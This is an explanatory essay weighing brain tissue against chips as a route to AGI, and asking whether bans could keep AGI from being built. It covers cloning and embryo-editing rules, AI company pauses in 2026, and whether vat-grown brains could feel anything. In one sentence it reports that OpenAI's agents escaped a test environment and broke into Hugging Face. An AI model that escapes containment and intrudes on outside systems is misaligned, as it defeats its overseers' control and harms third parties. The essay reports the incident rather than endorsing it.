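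But an embryo can grow a brain without anyone needing to understand its proteins. The instructions are in the DNA, and biologists can use them without being able to write them. Breeders changed animals for thousands of years before anyone knew what DNA was. The argument about instruments is also weaker for dead tissue, which researchers can slice and photograph, than for a living brain, where nobody can yet record every neuron.

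Embryos show that people could grow an ordinary human brain without understanding it, but not that they could grow one the size of a building. Getting enough cells would be simple in principle, since 23 extra rounds of division would multiply the neurons about 8.4 million-fold (2²³). Arranging them would be much harder. The chemical signals that mark position in an embryo typically act over a millimetre or less, and many long axons reach their targets while the embryo is tiny, then stretch as it grows. Nobody knows what the same instructions would produce across 30 metres.

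Santilli wants a brain "perfectly engineered to solve certain engineering problems", which would require even more knowledge. Genetic changes can enlarge a mouse's cortex, but nobody knows which changes would make a brain good at designing bridges. Dettmers's objection is therefore much stronger against a new kind of brain than against a human brain in a vat.

### Getting information in and out

Cortical Labs' CL1, the device whose neurons played Doom, has one usable electrode for about every 3,400 neurons. At that ratio, the building-sized brain would need about 200 trillion electrodes.

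Santilli's brain might manage with far fewer connections to the outside world. A person learns about the world through a few million nerve fibres, including about a million from each eye, and shares ideas through speech and movement. Santilli's brain would only have to receive video and sound from its operators and give them hints. If all the tissue formed a single mind, a connection like one person's might be enough, just as a large company can announce a decision in one sentence.

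Even a million contacts would be thousands of times as many as most brain implants have today. The contacts would also have to last for decades, but scar tissue often weakens the signals electrodes pick up.

An alternative is to grow the sense organs too. *Alien neuropunk slaver civilizations*, an online discussion, imagines aliens who study biology and neurology before they invent electronics, and who run their machines with brains grown in vats. Some of these brains have laboratory-grown eyes and muscles. Nerves from real eyes would carry signals in a form the brain evolved to use, and might make many of their connections unaided, as they do in an embryo. But the eyes and muscles would have to be kept alive too, which would restore part of the body that the vat was supposed to replace.

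### Twenty years of school

A newly grown brain would know almost nothing. People take about 20 years to become engineers, and a brain made of the same neurons would probably learn no faster. It would also need the right signals at the right age. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first three months, and the kitten could barely see with that eye afterwards. So engineers would have to decide how to teach the brain before growing it.

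*Could in vitro brains power AI?* (2024), an essay by a writer who claims no expertise, suggests that artificial neural networks could teach the tissue by stimulating it through implants, adjusting its chemistry to help it learn, and repeating the lessons for as long as necessary. This might work for simple tasks. But to train a brain as an engineer, a program would have to judge engineering work well, and a program that could judge work well in many subjects might itself be close to AGI.

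The same essay says that a shipping container full of brain tissue could hold "the compute potential of 20,000 Einsteins". The volume is about right, since 20,000 brains would fill 26 cubic metres and a small container holds about 33. But Einstein's abilities depended on how his brain was organised and what he had learned, and tissue grown in a container would have neither.

Training the brain with rewards and punishments is another difficulty. *Alien neuropunk slaver civilizations* describes a society in which owners give a brain pleasant drugs when it builds a car correctly and stimulate its pain nerves when it makes a mistake. One participant points out that such a brain might spend 30 years building cars without a friend, a name or any idea of what a car is for. A brain clever enough to do engineering might be able to suffer, so its teachers couldn't treat it like a program they restart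 after each failed experiment.

Chips have a large advantage once training is finished. A developer can spend months training one model and then copy its weights to thousands of machines. A brain stores what it has learned in its synapses, and nobody can copy those into another brain. Teachers would have to start again with each new brain, and an infection or a failed pump could destroy decades of work.

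Copying a trained brain would mean measuring the strength of every synapse and reproducing the pattern in new tissue. Santilli says his idea probably implies mind uploading, which would require the same measurements. If people could measure a brain that completely, they could try to run the copy on a computer and would have much less reason to grow another brain.

### One giant brain or millions of small ones

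Linking separate brains would avoid several of these problems. Each brain would have a size and layout that already works, and operators could replace one that failed without losing the others. Optical cables could carry signals between brains almost instantly, though signals would still take milliseconds to travel within each one.

The number of links would depend on the design. Hofman gives the number needed to connect every unit in a network directly to every other:

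connections = number of units × (number of units − 1)

For 7.7 million brains, that comes to about 59 trillion links. The human cortex works with far fewer. Hofman estimates that each of its modules connects to about 1,000 others, so a signal can travel between any two modules in about two steps. If each brain in the building linked to 1,000 others, a well-designed network could get a message to any of them in three steps, because 1,000³ is a billion.

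Carrying signals between brains by cable would be easier than connecting the electrodes. About 200 million axons join the two halves of a human brain. At one spike a second and a few bits per spike, they carry less than a billion bits a second, which a fast home internet connection can handle. But matching that link with electrodes would take around 200 million contacts in each brain. A looser link might need far fewer, since by one estimate only about 6,200 axons join a typical pair of areas within the same half of the cortex.

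We don't know how much cleverer linked brains would be than separate ones. The roughly 7.5 million people in Hong Kong already share ideas by talking and writing, and a building full of brains that communicated no better would have about as much intellectual capacity as a city. Faster links might let the brains think together in ways that people can't. In 2015 Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues at Duke University used electrodes to join the brains of up to four rats, and the groups did as well as or better than single rats on simple tasks. This is slight evidence that linked brains can cooperate, but it doesn't show that a million of them would form one superior mind.

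### Would brains escape Moore's Law?

Neurons don't need transistors, so the end of Moore's Law would not directly limit what they could do. But research on neurons depends on computing. DNA sequencers use electronic sensors and produce data that only software can assemble. Computers also trace neurons through millions of microscope images, and electrode arrays are chips.

This dependence is easy to exaggerate. Existing computers would still work if new ones stopped getting better. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, much faster than Moore's Law would predict, largely because new chemistry let machines read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Electrodes are thousands of times larger than the smallest parts of a modern transistor, so older chip factories can make them.

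Brain mapping relies more heavily on cheap computing. Storing the two zettabytes of images needed to map a human brain would cost about $30 billion at $15 per terabyte. Cheaper storage would greatly help researchers who wanted to design a brain from such a map, but they would not need the map if they let the tissue develop as it does in an embryo.

The end of Moore's Law would therefore slow the biological route but not block it, and would give biologists more of the long time they would need to catch up with chips. *Could in vitro brains power AI?* includes a guess that useful systems might be possible 15 to 20 years after 2024. Adding 20 years to educate a brain would put the first results at about 2060.

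### Chips against tissue

At one H100 per brain, matching the building would take 7.7 million chips. They would cost about $230 billion at the 2023 price and use 5.4 gigawatts.

The cost of the building is almost impossible to estimate. If brain tissue were as cheap to produce as meat, at $10 a kilogram, 10,000 tonnes would cost $100 million. At the CL1's price of 17.5 cents per neuron, as many neurons as 7.7 million brains have would cost about $10¹⁷, or a thousand years of world output. The table compares the two routes:

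| | Chips | Building-sized brain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5.4 gigawatts | 154 megawatts, plus pumps and other life support |
| Speed of each part | Billions of steps a second | At most a few hundred spikes a second |
| Time to cross 30 metres | 0.15 microseconds by optical cable | 0.3 to 30 seconds |
| Copying what it has learned | Minutes or hours | No known method |
| Time to first result | Useful systems exist now | Probably decades |
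| Cost | About $230 billion | $100 million for tissue at the price of meat; $10¹⁷ at the CL1's price |
| Present evidence | Systems that some people already call AGI | Small cultures that play simple games badly |

The brain's clearest advantage over chips is its energy efficiency, but the size of that advantage depends on how much computation a mind needs. Dettmers estimates that the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s. At that rate, matching one 20-watt brain would take a million H100s drawing 700 megawatts, or about 3.4 megawatts at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for ordinary chips. Carlsmith's best guess is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which a chip at that limit could perform on only 3.4 watts, less than a brain uses. Engineered brains would therefore be most useful if the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks and nobody finds a simpler way to do the same work.

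## Could AGI be possible and affordable and still never be built?

AGI could be possible and affordable and still never be built, but only if everyone able to build it kept refusing to. Bans on cloning people and editing human embryos have mostly held, largely because few people would gain by breaking them. Whoever builds AGI could gain far more money and power. In 2026, AI companies delayed some models but did not agree to stop. Brains in vats would probably be easier to ban. The moral case against them would also be stronger, because a working human brain might be a person even without a body.

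### The most willing builder

People who think restraint is hopeless can argue as follows:

1. AGI is possible and affordable.
2. Whoever builds it expects to gain a lot of money or power.
3. Many companies and governments could build it, and none of them can trust the others to hold back.
4. So sooner or later, one of them will build it.

If AGI is possible and affordable, it will stay unbuilt only if every group able to build it decides not to. Suppose there are 20 such groups, and each has a 90 percent chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

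In practice, these decisions affect one another. A law can stop every company in a country at once, and a treaty can bind several countries. A government that wants AGI mainly because it fears a rival's AGI would have less reason to build it if the rival stopped. So the argument is strong only if the groups can't make agreements and check that others keep them.

Countries sometimes fail to hold back from a technology, even after agreeing to ban it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. It expected a military advantage, and the treaty provided no inspections. Restraint has worked better with human reproductive technology.

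### Thirty years without a cloned person

In 1996 Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration. The United States never passed a federal ban, though some states have their own.

Cloning a person is probably possible, because Chinese researchers cloned two macaques in 2017, but nobody has credibly reported doing it. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence.

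The law is only part of the reason. Dolly was the one success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and the macaque researchers transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. A similar attempt in people would put many women through failed pregnancies to produce a child who might be ill. Few people want a clone enough to accept that, and a country without clones is at no disadvantage to one that has them.

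### He Jiankui and the ban on edited babies

Embryo editing is a harder test, because someone has already broken the rule. When He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, China had no crime specifically covering his actions, and a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China later changed its civil and criminal codes to forbid implanting edited human embryos in people or animals (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

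Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, which found 70 with clear policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. Most European Union members have ratified the Oviedo Convention, which prohibits heritable editing, and Germany, Canada and Australia have passed their own bans, according to The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024). In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

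The rule failed to stop one scientist, but no further births have become public since 2019. It is less clear whether the rule will last, because many of its supporters object to the danger rather than to editing itself. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". South Africa's 2024 guidelines were more encouraging than other countries' rules, according to Zou and colleagues.

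Embryo editing is also getting safer. In June 2026, Columbia University researchers reported editing early embryos without detectable chromosome damage, though they called clinical use "premature" (Hurt, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, 2026). Cathy Tie, who runs the New York start-up Origin Genomics, hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). The legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest.

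### Why AI is harder to stop

Embryo editing has a small market because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened. Hank Greely of Stanford University says that editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

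Governments also see AI as a contest, while no president has spoken of cloning babies that way. President Donald Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. His administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".

Large AI projects are easier to detect than embryo editing, though. Embryo editing needs only a small laboratory and a fertility clinic, and the public learned of He Jiankui's experiment after the twins were born. If training an AGI took 10²⁷ FLOP, it would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for a year, even at full speed, and the chips would draw 22 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors could look for a data center that large using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales.

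Inspectors would have much more trouble enforcing a ban after training. A developer or a thief can copy a finished model's weights onto a few disks. If the model takes only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run and fits in an H100's memory, each copy needs about one H100. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find every copy, so a ban would have to stop the first AGI from being built.

### What AI companies did in 2026

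OpenAI has held models back twice. In July its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

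In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse on safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Only about two months later, by late November, it had released a successor, Astra 6.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*.

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself. But Amodei called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build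 it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated shortly beforehand that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks at that rate would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old rate. And UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, so progress didn't stop entirely.

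Outsiders can't confirm the delay either. TechTrenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that the company released new products ten days before its share sale. The delay may well be real, but rivals who can't verify it have little reason to match it.

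### A shared ceiling

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most ambitious company proposal. He wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can monitor their models better. He suggests loss, a model's prediction error, as one possible measure. Loss on OpenAI's test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones.

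A ceiling based only on loss would miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although nearly three years of progress separated them. Most of the improvement came from training after pretraining, so a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of it. Developers also test on different data, so a loss of 0.70 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.70 at another. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

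In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Amodei gives up on a pause too easily. He says the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only if America stops while China continues. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether the obstacle is getting an agreement or whether Amodei opposes a lasting stop even where it is feasible.

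### What governments did

The White House accord of September 2026 committed six technology companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also told Fox News he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports.

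The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI risks. They agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks.

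Neither government has proposed to stop building more capable systems, but some politicians want to go further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban might still allow an AGI no more capable than a person, depending on how lawmakers defined superintelligence.

### From a delay to "never"

If AGI was going to arrive in 2032 and a six-month pause moves it to 2033, it still arrives. To make "eventually" false, people would have to stop AGI permanently. They would need to:

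- include every country that has, or could get, enough chips
- agree on what they are banning, and update the limits as methods improve
- let inspectors check data centres without exposing military or commercial secrets
- keep the ban through elections, wars and changes of opinion

Even a very reliable ban would probably fail eventually if its yearly risk of failure never fell. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and its chance of lasting 500 years is under 1 percent.

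But the risk might fall as the ban became normal and inspectors gained experience. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the ban would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who call AGI inevitable must assume that the risk of someone breaking a ban won't fall fast enough for the ban to last. The record on cloning gives some hope that it can, although cloning never offered rewards like those AI developers expect.

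### Cheap chips make bans harder

At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $1 billion. Only large companies and governments could pay that, so inspectors enforcing a ban on AGI would have relatively few organisations to watch. If price-performance kept doubling every 1.7 years, the cost would fall to about $1 million in 17 years, and inspectors would have to watch small firms and wealthy individuals too. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the cost would stay at $1 billion. The end of Moore's Law could therefore make a ban easier to enforce, and so help prevent AGI even if the largest companies could already afford it.

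Better methods could undo this advantage. At the 2.1-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, developers would need a thousandth of the computation after a little over nine years. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would then allow systems that had once needed 10³⁰. A ban on large training runs would probably slow this progress, because some improvements show their full value only at large scale. Inspectors would still have to keep lowering the limit.

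Governments already control who can buy chips. On 16 November the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The aim was to stay ahead of China, not to stop AI, but a ban on AGI could use the same controls because only three companies make the most advanced logic chips.

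### Laws that overlook a brain in a vat

The laws on embryo editing would do little to stop Santilli's engineered brain. They mostly forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because the child could pass the changes on. A brain grown from edited stem cells would involve no pregnancy and have no descendants.

Embryo research rules would matter only if engineers began with an embryo. Many countries forbid growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, long before it has a brain. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidelines so that longer experiments could be allowed where the public and the law support them. But organoids usually start as skin cells, so the 14-day limit doesn't apply.

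The ISSCR's guidelines cover organoids but don't require special ethical review for most work on brain organoids in a dish, because the society found no evidence that these organoids are conscious or feel pain. It advises researchers to watch for new concerns as organoids mature for longer or become more complex.

Commercial use is already growing. In March 2026 the data-centre company DayOne announced plans for sites in Singapore and Melbourne that would run on Cortical Labs' neuron-based computers. The Singapore site could eventually hold 1,000 of them, each with 200,000 to 800,000 neurons in a separate dish. Together they would contain less than 1 percent as many neurons as one human brain. Some critics want a moratorium on such businesses before companies have too much money at stake to admit that the tissue might matter morally.

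### Could isolated tissue feel anything?

People usually judge whether a creature is in pain by what it says or does. An isolated brain can't cry out, pull away or protect an injury, so researchers would have to rely on its structure and electrical activity.

Marcello Massimini of the University of Milan and his colleagues developed a test of consciousness for patients who can't respond. They stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response, and measure how far a computer can compress the recording. The response is simple and compresses well in dreamless sleep or under many anaesthetics, but in people who are awake or dreaming it is complicated and spreads widely, so it compresses badly. In a 2016 study, one cut-off score separated conscious from unconscious states in all 150 people whom the researchers used to set it.

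Those people could report, then or later, whether they had been aware of anything. An organoid can't, so nobody can check whether the same score means the same thing for it. The test would be more informative for a whole human brain in a vat, because the researchers calibrated the test on brains with that structure.

Similar brain waves are weaker evidence. In 2019 Alysson Muotri's laboratory in San Diego reported that organoids about ten months old produced activity with some features of premature babies' brain waves. But two systems can have similar brain waves and different experiences, and babies have many brain structures that organoids lack.

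Theories of consciousness disagree about what else to look for. According to global workspace theory, a brain is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialised regions. An organoid has no network for doing this, but a whole brain would. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole, so even a small organoid might have a trace of experience. Other researchers think feeling comes from regulating a living body, in which case even a complete brain in a vat might feel nothing unless its life support imitated a body well enough.

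### "Far too simple"

Many organoid researchers think these worries are premature. Today's organoids mostly resemble a fetal brain before the third trimester, and many scientists think a fetus can't feel pain before about 24 weeks of pregnancy, when the connections that carry signals from the senses to the cortex are forming. The four joined organoids that respond to chilli pass a pain signal along a chain, but that doesn't necessarily mean they feel pain.

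This view is probably right about present organoids, because they lack the organisation of an animal's brain. Their small size alone wouldn't rule out feeling, since some biologists think that bees, which have about as many neurons, can feel. Too much caution would also hold back research that uses organoids to study diseases such as epilepsy, which cause a lot of suffering.

Today's organoids seem safe to use because they lack memory, senses and large-scale organisation. That reassurance can't extend to a brain that could do engineering, because a company that wanted general intelligence from brain tissue would have to add all three. As it came closer to succeeding, it would be less able to claim that the tissue was too simple to matter.

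### If the brain is a person

In many countries, doctors can declare people dead once their whole brain has permanently stopped working, even if a machine keeps their heart beating. By the same reasoning, a patient whose brain still worked after the rest of the body was gone would be alive. If a laboratory-grown brain had the same abilities, it is hard to see why its origin should make it less of a person.

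If an engineered brain were a person, owning it would be slavery and switching it off would be killing. It could not agree in advance to its creation or to the job it was made for. Early attempts would probably fail, and each failure might leave someone confused or in pain and unable to say so. A building of 7.7 million linked brains could hold one person or millions, and nobody knows how to determine the number.

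Engineers might try to avoid the problem by leaving out the circuits for pain or making the brain enjoy its work. Removing pain would prevent one kind of suffering, but not loneliness or boredom. Making a person who enjoys servitude might still be wrong, even if that person never complained.

Giving the brains rights would also make them much less commercially appealing. An owner who had to pay a brain, let it refuse work and support it for life would in effect be employing someone with very high medical costs. Like the ban on cloning, a ban on brains in vats would therefore probably hold better than a ban on AI, since companies that could use chips instead would have little to gain by breaking it.
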